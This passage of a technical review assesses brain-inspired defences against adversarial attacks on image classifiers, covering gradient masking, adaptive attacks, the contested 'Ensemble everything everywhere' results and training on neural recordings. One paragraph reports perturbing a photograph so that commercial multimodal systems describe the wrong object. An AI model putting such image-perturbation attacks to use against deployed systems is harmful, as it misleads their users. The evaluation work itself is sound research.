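| LGN penalty (Bansal and Kancharla) | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 23% | Ordinary network, 0% on RobustBench | Standard battery |
| LGN penalty (Bansal and Kancharla) | ImageNet | 4/255 | 48% | Their baseline, 43% | Standard attack |

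Testing with an adaptive attack matters less for the LGN penalty than for the other defences. The penalty adds no components to the finished network, so standard attacks already test the whole defence.

### Easy comparisons and small budgets

Akkaya and colleagues report that FDT improves adversarial robustness by 27%. This is a relative increase in average accuracy, from 26.3% for an undefended transformer to 33.3% for FDT. Without the random-noise test, the averages are 22.3% and 29.7%. An average over attacks is also the wrong summary, because an attacker will use whichever attack works best. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the most damaging attack in the set left FDT with 3.1% accuracy and the undefended transformer with 0.9%, so both networks fail for security purposes.

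The baseline for the LGN result on ImageNet is hard to explain. Bansal and Kancharla report 43% accuracy for a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, at an attack budget of 4/255. Liu and colleagues measured 0.0% for a plain ResNet-18 at a quarter of that budget. Either the baseline had some protection of its own or the attack was weak, and either way the five-point gain is hard to interpret.

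VOneNet beat trained defences by three points on the average of two tests, one for attacks and one for corruptions. Adversarial training was the best defence against attacks, and another training method was the best against corruptions, but each did little for the other problem. VOneNet did fairly well on both. That is a respectable result for a general-purpose vision system, but it is not evidence that VOneNet resists attackers better than adversarial training does.

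The budgets were also tiny. Dapello and colleagues chose them to spread out the scores of ordinary networks, which is reasonable for studying a correlation but less so for judging a defence. A budget of 1/1020 is a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, so rounding to whole numbers would erase the change when an attacker saved the picture in that format. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, a network with the V1 front end kept 9.0% accuracy at 1/255 and none at 2/255.

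Su and Kempe's retest on CIFAR-10 reached a similar conclusion. They put the front end before a small convolutional network and attacked the combined model with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the picture in small steps to raise the loss while keeping the change within a budget, here 8/255. The model kept 9.5% accuracy, below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. An adversarially trained network with almost the same accuracy on clean pictures kept 31.5%. Su and Kempe call the front end's robustness slight but genuine, since the plain network had none.

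### Noise and hard choices can hide the gradient

Noise can also make a test unreliable, as Su and Kempe's results show. AutoAttack, a standard battery of several attacks, normally finds more errors than PGD alone. It did so for the adversarially trained network, lowering accuracy from 31.5% under PGD to 26.2%. But the network with the noisy V1 front end scored 9.5% under PGD and 27.6% under AutoAttack, most likely because the noise kept sending AutoAttack's search in the wrong direction. Testing with AutoAttack alone would have made the V1 front end look slightly better than adversarial training.

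The robustness gain that Dapello and colleagues reported still looks real at the attack budgets they used, not just an effect of the noise in their model. At every step of their attack, they took ten gradient samples and followed the average direction. Accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew, and more steps lowered it further, as expected if the gradients are informative. Much of the robustness also remained when they switched the noise off during the attack.

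SAFER-AiD has the most impressive entry in the table but is harder to judge. Liu and colleagues write that the system inherently defends against gradient-based attacks because its choice of glimpses has no gradient, which specialists in evaluation would read as a description of gradient masking. In a fairer test with five fixed glimpses, which an attack can account for, it scored 36.5% at 4/255, still above the 30.8% for adversarial training. The full system scored 40.4% against attacks that did not account for how it chooses where to look, and Liu and colleagues say this test does not fairly assess how much the eye movements contribute.

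Even the 36.5% is open to doubt. The system keeps a random selection of pixels in each glimpse, so an attack that does not average over many selections will be too weak, and Liu and colleagues mention no such averaging. The adversarially trained network also came from a fast method that takes little compute. The four strong adversarially trained classifiers that Reznik and colleagues list all score above 36.5% at the same budget, though they are different networks. The version with fixed glimpses scored only 6.2% when a ResNet-18 replaced the ResNet-50 as the classifier, an oddly steep fall for a system meant to work with any classifier.

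SAFER-AiD's attackers did not know the glimpses in advance, whereas Gaziv and colleagues knew which crops their macaques would see. The defence may therefore have benefited more from the attackers' lack of knowledge than from any effect the glimpses had on the perturbation.

FDT has a similar weakness. To train its yes-or-no module, Akkaya and colleagues had to replace the hard decision with a smoother substitute that lets gradients through, but they did not use the substitute when they attacked the finished network. Against one of the gradient attacks, accuracy rose steadily as the module discarded more patches, from 7.1% with every patch kept to 46.7% with a target of keeping one in five. The undefended transformer scored 8.9% against the same attack, so mixing in coarse context did not help by itself. Discarding patches may remove the perturbation, or the hard decisions may be hiding the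 gradient. An attack through the smoother substitute would help to distinguish these explanations.

### How much of the benefit is biological

Any method that makes a network less sensitive to its input will help somewhat against small perturbations, and two papers found this without using any biology. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) reports better robustness from a plain penalty on input gradients. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) found the same on CIFAR-10, and more robustness when the penalty used the sum of the absolute slopes, the quantity in the approximation above. To show that the LGN matters, an experimenter would have to compare LGN-AR with a plain penalty of the same strength. LGN-AR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 35% under PGD and 23% under AutoAttack, so about a third of its apparent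 robustness disappeared under the stronger test, leaving it below the 26% that Su and Kempe got from a small adversarially trained network.

Liu and colleagues ran a partial control for SAFER-AiD in which the system looked at random squares. Under one type of attack, transferred from other networks at a budget of 16/255, random glimpses raised average accuracy by 9.0 to 17.8 points, and learned eye movements raised it by 13.3 to 21.6. Most of the benefit therefore came from dropping pixels and filling them in again, and the learned eye movements added about four points. A reconstruction network with no foveal centre might do nearly as well.

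VOneNet gives the clearest evidence because researchers have tested it by removing one component at a time. According to the NeurIPS (2020) meta-review's summary of these experiments, the gains came from the nonlinear cells and the noise, and the noise helped most. Dapello and colleagues add that noise alone does not explain the result, because noise and V1 filters together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Su and Kempe found an even stronger dependence on noise at the larger budget. Without noise, the V1 front end kept 0.9% accuracy under PGD and 0.0% under AutoAttack.

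Engineers were adding noise to networks as a defence before VOneNet, so any biological contribution would have to come from its particular filters or form of noise. Su and Kempe tested both. When they replaced the neuron-like noise with noise of constant strength, robust accuracy under PGD fell to almost nothing. This seems to favour the neuron-like noise, but the constant noise may just have been too weak, since it reduced accuracy on clean pictures by at most about 1.5 points, compared with almost 6 for the neuron-like noise.

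They then replaced the whole front end with a wavelet scattering transform, a fixed set of filters from signal processing not tuned to monkey data, followed by constant noise. Versions of this network kept 21% to 25% accuracy under PGD, more than twice the figure for the V1 front end. The version that kept 21% was only about two points less accurate on clean pictures than the network with the V1 front end. Without noise, the wavelet network scored 76% on clean pictures and 0.04% under attack.

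Wavelets are mathematically close to the Gabor filters used to describe V1, so the replacement still resembled the biological model. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues that a V1-like front end helps only if it matches the responses of real V1 neurons. This may be true of variations on VOneNet, but it can't be true of fixed front ends in general if wavelets, a standard tool from signal processing, do better. The benefit seems to come from combining filters at several scales with enough noise to force later layers to average, which doesn't require careful measurements from macaques. Later work has begun to separate these factors. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) adds a model of the stages before the cortex and runs its V1 stage without noise.

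### Are more brain-like networks more robust?

VOneNet started from the observation that networks with a better match to V1 were more robust. If this were generally true, researchers could seek robustness by making networks more brain-like, even without knowing which mechanism produces it. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) tested this idea on 144 networks. It compared their accuracy under AutoAttack with their scores on 105 measures from Brain-Score, a library that rates networks on their match to neural recordings and human behaviour, and on their performance on engineering tasks.

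The connection was weak on average. The mean neural score accounted for 9% of the variation in robust accuracy at 1/1020, the smallest budget Dapello and colleagues had used, and the mean behavioural score accounted for 6%. The original correlation of 0.85 corresponds to 72%, though it was based on one set of V1 recordings and fewer networks. At 1/255, the neural score accounted for 3% and the behavioural score for 0%, and neither result was statistically significant.

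Some individual measures did better. At the largest budget, the best neural predictor of robustness was how closely a network matched the responses of V2, the next area after V1, to natural textures. Networks that classified an object by its shape when shape and texture conflicted also tended to be more robust. Measures based on human brain scans were often negatively related to robustness. The paper plots all these correlations on an axis from −0.4 to 0.4, and a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation.

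Hoak and colleagues also found that the robust networks had similar profiles across the measures, while the profiles of fragile networks were scattered. They take this to mean that particular kinds of likeness to human vision lead to robustness, and suggest training networks to have them. A simpler explanation is adversarial training, which some networks in their collection had undergone and which by itself makes a network more brain-like. In Dapello and colleagues' data, the three networks with standard adversarial training matched V1 better than any network without it. If most of the robust networks got their robustness from the same kind of training, they would have similar profiles whether or not likeness to the brain contributed to robustness. Training networks to match brain recordings is a more direct test, because the experimenter changes the likeness and then measures the robustness.

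Hoak and colleagues left out all seven VOneNets because AutoAttack could not run on them, and they suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated these networks' robustness. One tool's failure to run is weak evidence for that. In Su and Kempe's retest, which is better evidence, the networks' robustness was low but above zero.

### Corruptions, unfamiliar attacks and combined defences

The gains on ordinary corruptions such as snow and blur are small, but they are easier to trust because these corruptions aren't computed from the model's gradients, so a defence can't improve its score by hiding them. FDT raised average accuracy on corrupted pictures from 56.0% to 57.8%. Its accuracy rose from 39.1% to 47.1% under heavy JPEG compression but fell from 25.9% to 20.9% under the heaviest defocus blur. The NeurIPS meta-review describes VOneNet's improvement on corruptions as marginal.

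Robustness to image corruptions may also conflict with robustness to adversarial attacks. According to the survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), removing the filters for fine detail from VOneNet's front end makes the network more robust to blur but less robust to white-box attacks. The survey also describes a later system that combines several V1 models, each suited to a particular attack or corruption. These results fit the view that such front ends are useful filters with different strengths better than the view that they capture one general mechanism behind human robustness.

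Copied mechanisms could also help against attacks that the developer did not foresee. Adversarial training tends to fit the kind of attack it trains on, whereas a fixed front end or a reconstruction step is not designed around any particular attack. VOneNet improved on its base network under three ways of measuring the perturbation. SAFER-AiD helped against transferred attacks and against one that estimates gradients by repeated queries. The query-based attack was mild, leaving the undefended networks with 46.7% accuracy at 4/255, a budget at which a gradient attack had reduced a plain ResNet-50 to zero. These black-box tests compared SAFER-AiD only with undefended networks, so they do not show whether it would have beaten an adversarially trained one.

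The most useful result would be a copied mechanism that makes an adversarially trained network even more robust. There is no obvious reason the two could not be combined, and a gain of even a few points would matter more than a large improvement over an undefended network. Bansal and Kancharla expect LGN-AR to combine well with existing defences, but leave testing it with adversarial training to future work.

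Some of these designs would be easier than others to add to a multimodal model. FDT modifies a vision transformer, a common choice for vision encoders, but a developer would have to retrain the encoder. SAFER-AiD needs no change to the network behind it, so it could in principle be placed in front of an existing encoder. But it learns where to look by being rewarded for the right label, and a multimodal model has to answer open-ended questions about a picture. If a user asks about small print in one corner, a system that keeps a third of the pixels could easily miss it.

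## A defence built on many resolutions and how it was tested

Eye movements and the uneven sharpness of human vision also inspired a defence that for a few months seemed to outperform adversarial training. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) reported that their image classifier, without any adversarial training, roughly matched the best adversarially trained networks on one standard benchmark and beat them on another. The defence then received more scrutiny than most brain-inspired defences. Another team attacked it adaptively and, after correcting a mistake of their own, still found that most of the reported robustness was gone.

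The defence has been tested only on small images, although its designers, too, see vision as a first step towards aligning stronger AI systems.

### Four versions of one picture

Human eyes make tiny involuntary jumps, called microsaccades, even when a person stares at a single point. The standard explanation is that these jumps refresh the light-sensitive cells and keep the image from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suspect that they also make vision more robust, because the brain judges an object from a stream of slightly different images. Larger eye movements make the images vary more, since an object looks blurrier and less colourful away from the centre of gaze.

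The defence gives a network similar variety all at once. For CIFAR pictures it makes four copies, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, and enlarges the small ones back to full size. If D_r shrinks a picture to r by r pixels and U enlarges it again, the copy at resolution r is

x_r = U(D_r(x) + n_r) + m_r, for r = 32, 16, 8 and 4,

where n_r and m_r are fresh random noise. The system also shifts each copy by up to 3 pixels and slightly varies its contrast and colour. The network receives all four copies as a single stack of 12 colour channels instead of the usual three, and learns to name the object from the whole stack.

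A perturbation made of fine detail mostly averages out in the copy that is only 4 pixels wide. The noise is also strong compared with the attack, with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 to 50 brightness steps, while the attacker may change each value by at most 8 steps.

The defence borrows a loose principle from biology rather than copying a circuit. Eyes deliver their views one after another, and the brain chooses where to look next. Fort and Lakshminarayanan speculate that viewers in Elsayed's experiment, who had little time to look, made mistakes because they saw only one or a few "frames". The later finding that longer viewing gave no clear protection counts against this, though it concerned much larger perturbations.

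### Combining the layers with CrossMax

The rest of the defence builds on the observation that an attack on one layer of a network mainly disrupts nearby layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple read-out on each layer of a ResNet152, a deep convolutional network, so that every layer gave its own scores for the classes. When they altered an image of a dog so that the final layer labelled it a car, the read-outs from most earlier layers still favoured "dog". Attacks on an early layer mainly disrupted other early layers, and attacks on a middle layer mainly disrupted the middle ones. If the layers voted, an attacker would have to fool many of them with the same small change.

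Averaging the scores is a poor way to count such votes, because one wildly confident layer can outweigh all the others. CrossMax, the defence's voting rule, takes its idea from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so there is nothing to gain from exaggerating. If Z_ℓc is the score that layer ℓ gives to class c, CrossMax works as follows:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score: A_ℓc = Z_ℓc − max_j Z_ℓj.
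2. From each class's results, subtract the highest result that any layer gives that class: B_ℓc = A_ℓc − max_m A_mc.
3. Take the k-th highest value of B_ℓc across the layers as the final score of class c, and predict the class with the highest final score.

Suppose a picture shows a cat and an attack has fooled the third of three layers. Each cell below gives the numbers for cat, dog and ship, in that order.

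| | Original scores | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 4, 3, 0 | 0, −1, −4 | 0, −1, −2 |
| Layer 2 | 5, 2, 3 | 0, −3, −2 | 0, −3, 0 |
| Layer 3 (fooled) | 0, 9, 1 | −9, 0, −8 | −9, 0, −6 |

The average scores are 3 for cat, 4.67 for dog and 1.33 for ship, so averaging picks dog. In CrossMax, step 1 subtracts 4, 5 and 9 from the three rows, and step 2 subtracts 0, 0 and −2 from the three columns. With k = 2, the final scores are 0 for cat, −1 for dog and −2 for ship, so CrossMax picks cat.

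For a real network with dozens of layers, Fort and Lakshminarayanan use k = 3. A class keeps a good score as long as three layers still support it, so an attacker has to undermine the true class almost everywhere. The order of the subtractions also matters. When the rule was applied to ten separately trained networks instead of layers, with an attack budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 22%, compared with 4% without either subtraction and 0% with the two swapped.

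### The original results

The strongest version combined the answers of three of these networks, trained separately, by using CrossMax again. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested it at 8/255 with the variant of AutoAttack meant for models that use randomness. It scored 71.9% on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100, a harder set of same-sized pictures in 100 classes. The leading adversarially trained networks on RobustBench scored 73.7% and 42.7%. With a little adversarial training added, the defence reached 78.1% and 51.3%, ahead of the leaders on both.

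On CIFAR-10, the four resolutions alone gave about 40% robust accuracy. Voting among the layers added about 10 points, and combining three networks added about 20 more. A much smaller network trained from scratch scored 64%, so the result did not depend on pretraining with a large photo collection.

A careful reader could already have doubted the results. The large network's CIFAR-10 scores came from 128 pictures, so the sampling error was about 8 points either way, more than the claimed lead. Robustness also appeared only when the team trained with a small learning rate, and it peaked early and then declined.

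The same results include lower figures, taken at the end of the attacks. On CIFAR-100, the version without adversarial training scored 37.3% on this measure, compared with the headline 48.2%. The headline figure seems to come from running the attacked pictures through the model again, when new random noise could undo an error the attack had already found. On the lower measure, this version trails the RobustBench leader, and the version with light adversarial training, at 43.0%, only matches it.

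The lack of an adaptive attack was a more serious gap. Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran the hardest version of AutoAttack but, "for fairness", did not tune it, which suits a leaderboard better than a test of security.

They checked for gradient masking by removing parts of CrossMax. On CIFAR-100, a lightly adversarially trained network kept 57.8% accuracy with the full rule and 40.6% with a plain average. Accuracy did not collapse, and they took this as a sign that the rule was not accidentally hiding gradients. But the check changed only the voting rule, so it could not detect masking caused by the random noise. The 17-point drop could also mean that CrossMax masks gradients to some extent.

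### How the defence hid its gradients

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues concluded in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) that both the randomness and CrossMax had badly masked the gradients. Their team included Nicholas Carlini, whom Fort and Lakshminarayanan had thanked for useful discussions.

The randomness interferes with attacks in much the same way as VOneNet's noise. Every pass through the network uses new noise, shifts and colour changes, so a gradient computed on one pass is partly random.

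The table above shows how CrossMax adds to the problem. If the fooled layer's score for dog rises from 9 to 100, none of the three final scores changes. That protects the vote from one overconfident layer, but the gradient then carries no information about that layer. The final scores depend on a handful of numbers from a few layers at any moment, and a small change to the picture can switch which layers count. Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw this as a strength because the attacker has to keep adapting to these switches, but it makes errors harder to find without necessarily making them rarer.

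Researchers can test whether an attack is strong enough to support a claim of robustness. They modify the defended network slightly so that every test picture has an adversarial example within the allowed perturbation size, then run the attack, which should succeed on nearly every picture. On this defence, Zhang and colleagues measured a success rate of about 60%. Many of the pictures that seemed to resist attack in the original tests may therefore have adversarial examples that the attack failed to find.

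### The mistake, the correction and the reply

Zhang and colleagues then attacked the defence with techniques that accounted for both kinds of masking. The first version of their paper, from November 2024, wrongly put the defence's robust accuracy close to zero.

The attack ran for up to 20 rounds. Each round limited its change to 8/255 but measured it from the previous round's output instead of the original picture, so the changes accumulated. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, measured a total change of 15.8/255 after the second round and 23.6/255 after the third. After 20 rounds the total could reach 160/255, well over half the brightness range. A change of that size can make the original picture unrecognizable, so errors on such pictures don't measure robustness at 8/255.

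Fort found the problem when he tried to reproduce the attack shortly before NeurIPS in December 2024, where he and Lakshminarayanan had a workshop poster on the defence. Jie Zhang confirmed it by email on 10 December, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, publicly called it "an unfortunate mistake" two days later. Fort published his note in January 2025. In February, Zhang and colleagues released a revised evaluation that kept to the budget, and they thanked Fort for finding the bug.

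| Robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading adversarially trained network on RobustBench | 73.7% | 42.7% |
| Strongest version without adversarial training (Fort and Lakshminarayanan) | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| Version tested by Zhang and colleagues, before the adaptive attack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Same version, corrected adaptive attack (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.9% | 13.6% |
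| Larger version, adaptive attack within the budget (Fort) | No figure | Over 20% |

The correction matters because a defence that keeps 11% to 14% still has some value, unlike one near zero. But the defence lost most of its apparent robustness, and a stronger attack could lower the corrected figures further.

Fort objected that Zhang and colleagues had tested a model based on a quick public demonstration. His own test used read-outs from all 54 layers of a ResNet152 and gave a preliminary figure of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. His objection to the choice of model is fair, but Zhang and colleagues used only 100 pictures, so their 13.6% has a sampling error of about 7 points either way, and the top of that range is close to Fort's figure. Even if Fort's figure is more accurate, it is less than half of the 48% originally reported and about half of what adversarial training achieves.

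Fort also questioned whether all the remaining errors were genuine. At a lecture at EPFL, he showed the audience two pictures altered within the usual limit. The model had labelled a house as a road and a sea as a mountain. Choosing from a short list of classes, the audience mostly picked the same wrong labels. Fort argues that the changes had altered what the pictures showed, and that benchmarks should not count such cases as failures.

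This could be true of some CIFAR pictures, which are so small and blurred that people sometimes struggle with the originals. But two pictures are a very small sample, and a short list of answers makes agreement easier. Fort's note describes no comparison with unaltered pictures or with the same noise turned upside down, the control that Elsayed and colleagues used. If the scoring is too harsh, it is presumably too harsh on adversarially trained networks as well, so a fairer rule might not improve the defence's position relative to them. The demonstration is also hard to reconcile with Fort's view that small changes generally don't make a person see something else.

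### Why human-looking changes were misleading

Some of the most persuasive evidence for the defence was visual. When a program searches for a picture that an ordinary network will score highly as an apple, the result usually looks like static. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran the search on their network, starting from plain grey, they got recognisable apples. The search also turned a photograph of a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle, and it turned a cloud into a mountain, with the cloud's white areas as snow.

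They proposed the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, which holds that a model will be robust if the attacks against it typically make sense to people. There was some reason to believe this, because adversarially trained networks have perceptually aligned gradients, meaning that the changes that most increase the score of a class also make the picture look more like that class to a person. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found this property under randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer.

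Those results show that robust networks have aligned gradients, but the hypothesis needs aligned gradients to produce robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested this in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* by training networks directly to have aligned gradients, and the networks became significantly more robust. The connection therefore holds in both directions, at least for networks trained that way. But aligned gradients don't measure how robust a network is. Attacks on the *Ensemble everything everywhere* defence were strikingly interpretable to humans, yet its robust accuracy was only 11% to 14% in the corrected evaluation. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) also distinguishes weak, "bayes-aligned" and excessive degrees of robustness, which affect alignment and accuracy differently.

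The pictures could look so good while the defence was weak for at least two reasons. First, Fort and Lakshminarayanan allowed changes of up to 128/255, sixteen times the usual budget, to turn a pear into apples. A search with that much freedom reveals what the network responds to most strongly, whereas security at 8/255 depends on small changes. Second, when gradients are masked, the small changes that a simple search finds may be quite unlike the ones it misses.

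Attacks can also produce pictures that people recognise because of how the search is done, rather than because of the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan wrote the perturbation as a sum of components at many resolutions, and added random shifts and noise during the search. Attacks then produced recognisable pictures even on ordinary classifiers and on CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and captions into comparable vectors. Small perturbations easily fool CLIP, so a network doesn't have to be robust for attacks on it to produce recognisable pictures. The defended network shrinks and shifts every input and adds noise to it, so any attack has to work through much the same filter. This probably explains a good part of why the pictures were so convincing.

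### Making pictures and inspecting models

The same technique has held up better as a way to make pictures. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, used it to turn CLIP into an image generator without any further training. They write the picture as

I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ_r resize₂₂₄(P_r) ),

where P_r is an adjustable picture r pixels wide, r runs from 1 to 224, and the tanh function keeps every brightness value between 0 and 1. The method adjusts all the components together so that CLIP's vector for the picture points in nearly the same direction as its vector for a caption. Nothing stops the search from using only the finest component, which could represent any picture by itself. In practice, the search spreads the change across all of them, and large shapes emerge along with the detail.

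Generating a picture takes 100 steps, or a few seconds on one graphics processor. Its mix of coarse and fine detail resembles that of natural photographs. Fort and Whitaker also reconstructed the main content and style of photographs from CLIP's summary of them, which compresses 150,528 brightness values into 512 numbers. But the quality varies between runs and captions, some versions of CLIP work badly for no obvious reason, and no complete theory explains why the method avoids noise-like solutions.

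In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan used this method with open models similar to CLIP to alter a photograph of a sea turtle, and three of the four commercial multimodal systems they tried described a cannon. The change was 30/255, almost four times the usual limit. This is evidence that a weakness in vision can carry over to large multimodal models. The team tested the defence only on CIFAR classifiers and left even ImageNet to future work, so the results don't show whether it would protect multimodal models.

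Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), including both Fort and Tramèr, have since used the technique to look inside multimodal models. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, they asked how early a model represents a picture of something and the word for it in similar ways. They took the internal vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at a chosen layer of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and used the multi-resolution search to build a picture whose vector at that layer pointed the same way. They counted the word and the image as aligned at that layer if GPT-5, which had played no part in the search, recognised Jupiter in the picture.

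Earlier work had found such alignment only in the middle and late layers. Wybitul and colleagues found it at the first layer for more than half of the animals they tried, about half of the activities and about 70% of the seasons. GPT-5 had a hint about the category in these tests, which helps a lot when there are only four seasons. Without hints, it reliably recognised only the animals. The tests failed for famous people and nationalities at every layer, though this may only mean that the search went wrong.

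The pictures also look less like their targets to a person than the earlier work might suggest. Some contain words describing the target instead of an image of it. GPT-5 could recognise many others, but a person would not easily identify them.

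## Training models on brain data

The V1 front end and the multi-resolution defence both started from a guess about which feature of biological vision matters. Neural-data regularization avoids that guess by penalising an ordinary network when its internal activity departs from an animal's. If the animal's neurons encode whatever makes its vision robust, the network might learn it too. Several teams have reported robustness gains since 2019, mostly over undefended networks and against very weak attacks.

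### Comparing similarities instead of neurons

A network's units don't correspond one to one with neurons, so a developer can't simply train each unit to match a neuron's activity. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) instead trained a network to respond similarly to pictures that produce similar patterns of activity in a mouse's visual cortex.

For each picture i, the recorded responses form a list rᵢ with one number per neuron, in which reliable neurons count for more. Let r̄ be the average list over all pictures. The similarity of pictures i and j is

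S_ij = e_i · e_j, where e_i = (r_i − r̄) / ‖r_i − r̄‖.

The value is 1 if both pictures shift the neurons' activity away from its average in the same way, 0 if the two shifts are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. These values form the similarity matrix, which has one row and one column per picture. Its size doesn't depend on the number of neurons or units, so the mouse's matrix and the network's matrix have the same shape.

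Training then minimises

L = L_task + λ · L_similarity,

where L_task is the usual classification loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For each pair of pictures,

L_similarity = [artanh(S_ij of the network) − artanh(S_ij of the brain)]².

The artanh function stretches the ends of the scale, so a mismatch between 0.90 and 0.95 counts more than one between 0 and 0.05. Nobody knows which layer of a network corresponds to mouse V1, so Li and colleagues used a mixture of five layers whose weights were learned during training. The weight usually ended up on a single layer.

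The raw recordings were too noisy to use directly, because a neuron responds differently each time the same picture appears and the mice saw most pictures only once. Similarities computed from single showings correlated at just 0.39 with averages over repeated showings. The team therefore trained a small network to predict each neuron's response from the picture, the mouse's pupil and its running speed, and used the predictions in place of the recordings. That raised the correlation to 0.73. The final target was a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix of similarities between pictures, covering about 12.5 million different pairs.

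### Results from mice and macaques

Li and colleagues showed each picture for half a second to head-fixed mice on a treadmill. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures, with a penalty when its similarities between pictures differed from those in the mice's neural responses. Under the heaviest random noise, the network was about 50% accurate, compared with about 20% for the same network without the penalty.

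Because random noise doesn't test resistance to deliberate attacks, the team also searched for the smallest change that would flip each network's answer on each of 1,000 pictures. The median was 0.0025 of the brightness range for the ordinary network and 0.0034 for the brain-trained one. In an image file with 256 brightness levels, those are 0.64 and 0.87 of one step. For the adversarially trained network that the paper cites for comparison, the figure was 0.029, or about 7.4 steps.

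Li and colleagues rightly point out that their penalty is not tuned to one kind of attack and that it helped under several ways of measuring the change to a picture. But a network that fails on half its pictures after a change of less than one brightness step is still close to defenceless.

In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) recorded V1 neurons in two awake macaques over 32 sessions. They then trained one network to classify pictures and predict the neurons' responses, using the same early layers for both tasks. Li and colleagues had argued against this approach because the final prediction step can compensate for many differences, so a network can predict the neurons well while organising pictures quite differently from the brain.

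Safarani's network nevertheless did better than an ordinary one on 9 of 14 image corruptions, mainly noise, blur and digital artefacts. It did no better on weather effects such as snow. The paper's main text includes no tests against adversarial attacks.

The strongest results against attacks come from inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the late visual area that Guo and colleagues attacked. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) recorded from six macaques and trained the late stage of a network to match the recordings. They tested the match on monkeys whose recordings they had not used in training. Networks that matched IT more closely also made more humanlike mistakes and were more robust to attacks.

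The table lists the main gains, most of which Mineault and colleagues compiled in their roadmap. COCO is a set of everyday photographs, which the monkeys had not seen.

| Recordings | Test pictures | Disturbance | Gain over an undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 mouse V1 neurons, 5,100 pictures (Li and colleagues) | Greyscale CIFAR-10 | Random noise, standard deviation 0.08 | 22.5 points |
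| Same | Same | Smallest successful attack, median | From 0.64 to 0.87 brightness steps |
| 458 macaque V1 neurons, 24,075 pictures (Safarani and colleagues) | Small greyscale ImageNet pictures | 14 ordinary corruptions | 9% |
| 188 macaque IT neurons, 2,880 pictures (Dapello and colleagues) | Pictures of the kind the monkeys saw | PGD attack, 0.26 brightness steps | 20.9 points |
| Same | COCO photographs | PGD attack, 0.51 brightness steps | 11.1 points |

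Safarani's 9% is probably a relative gain, because the paper's robustness score divides each accuracy by the ordinary network's accuracy.

The gain of 20.9 points was measured at a small attack budget, about the same as the smallest one used on VOneNet. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 is about sixteen times larger. These networks are easier to evaluate than VOneNet and the multi-resolution defence. The penalty, like the LGN one, adds no component to the finished network, so a standard attack tests the whole defence.

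Dapello and colleagues also report that the gains carried over to pictures with different statistics, but not to kinds of object missing from the recordings. If this holds generally, the recordings used to train a general-purpose model would have to cover roughly everything it needs to recognise.

### How much the recordings contribute

As with the LGN penalty, the important control is a similar penalty without the biological information. When Li and colleagues trained on a scrambled similarity matrix, the median attack needed 0.0030 of the brightness range, an improvement about half as large as the real matrix gave. Matching an ordinary image network instead of a mouse gave 0.0028.

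Other teams disagree about how much of the benefit scrambling removes. Safarani and colleagues got no benefit from scrambled responses. In *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022), which used about 100 neurons from each anaesthetised monkey, scrambled and real data produced nearly the same accuracy on clean pictures, but the network trained on real data withstood attacks better. In both experiments that attacked the two kinds of network, those trained on real recordings were more robust. This is decent evidence that the brain data helps, though neither experiment suggests that it helps much.

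The most recent test is less encouraging. Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026), in *Monkey upload*, matched three stages of a small network to recordings from V1, V4 (an area between the other two) and IT. They expected matching three areas to work better than matching one. They tried three ways of measuring the match, trained each version ten times, and tested it on 19 kinds of corruption. The best method improved accuracy on four of the 19, the second on two, and the third on none. Scrambling the recordings made no difference for the second method.

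Jain and colleagues did not test their network against attacks, and it scored only about 45% on clean pictures, so the result is weak evidence about strong models. It does show how much can depend on the choice of loss function. Matching all three areas also slowed training, taking about 77 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 14 seconds for ordinary training.

### A simulated brain with nothing hidden

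Animal experiments mix up two possible reasons for a small gain. Brain activity may contain little that helps a network resist attacks, or the recordings may be too few and too noisy to convey it. Mineault and colleagues separated these by replacing the brain with a network they could record completely:

1. They adversarially trained a small network, the teacher, on MNIST-1D, an artificial data set that a program can generate in any quantity.
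2. They trained one student network on the teacher's labels alone.
3. They trained another on the labels and on the teacher's internal similarities at three layers, using only clean examples.
4. They attacked the students and compared them with networks that had adversarial training of their own.

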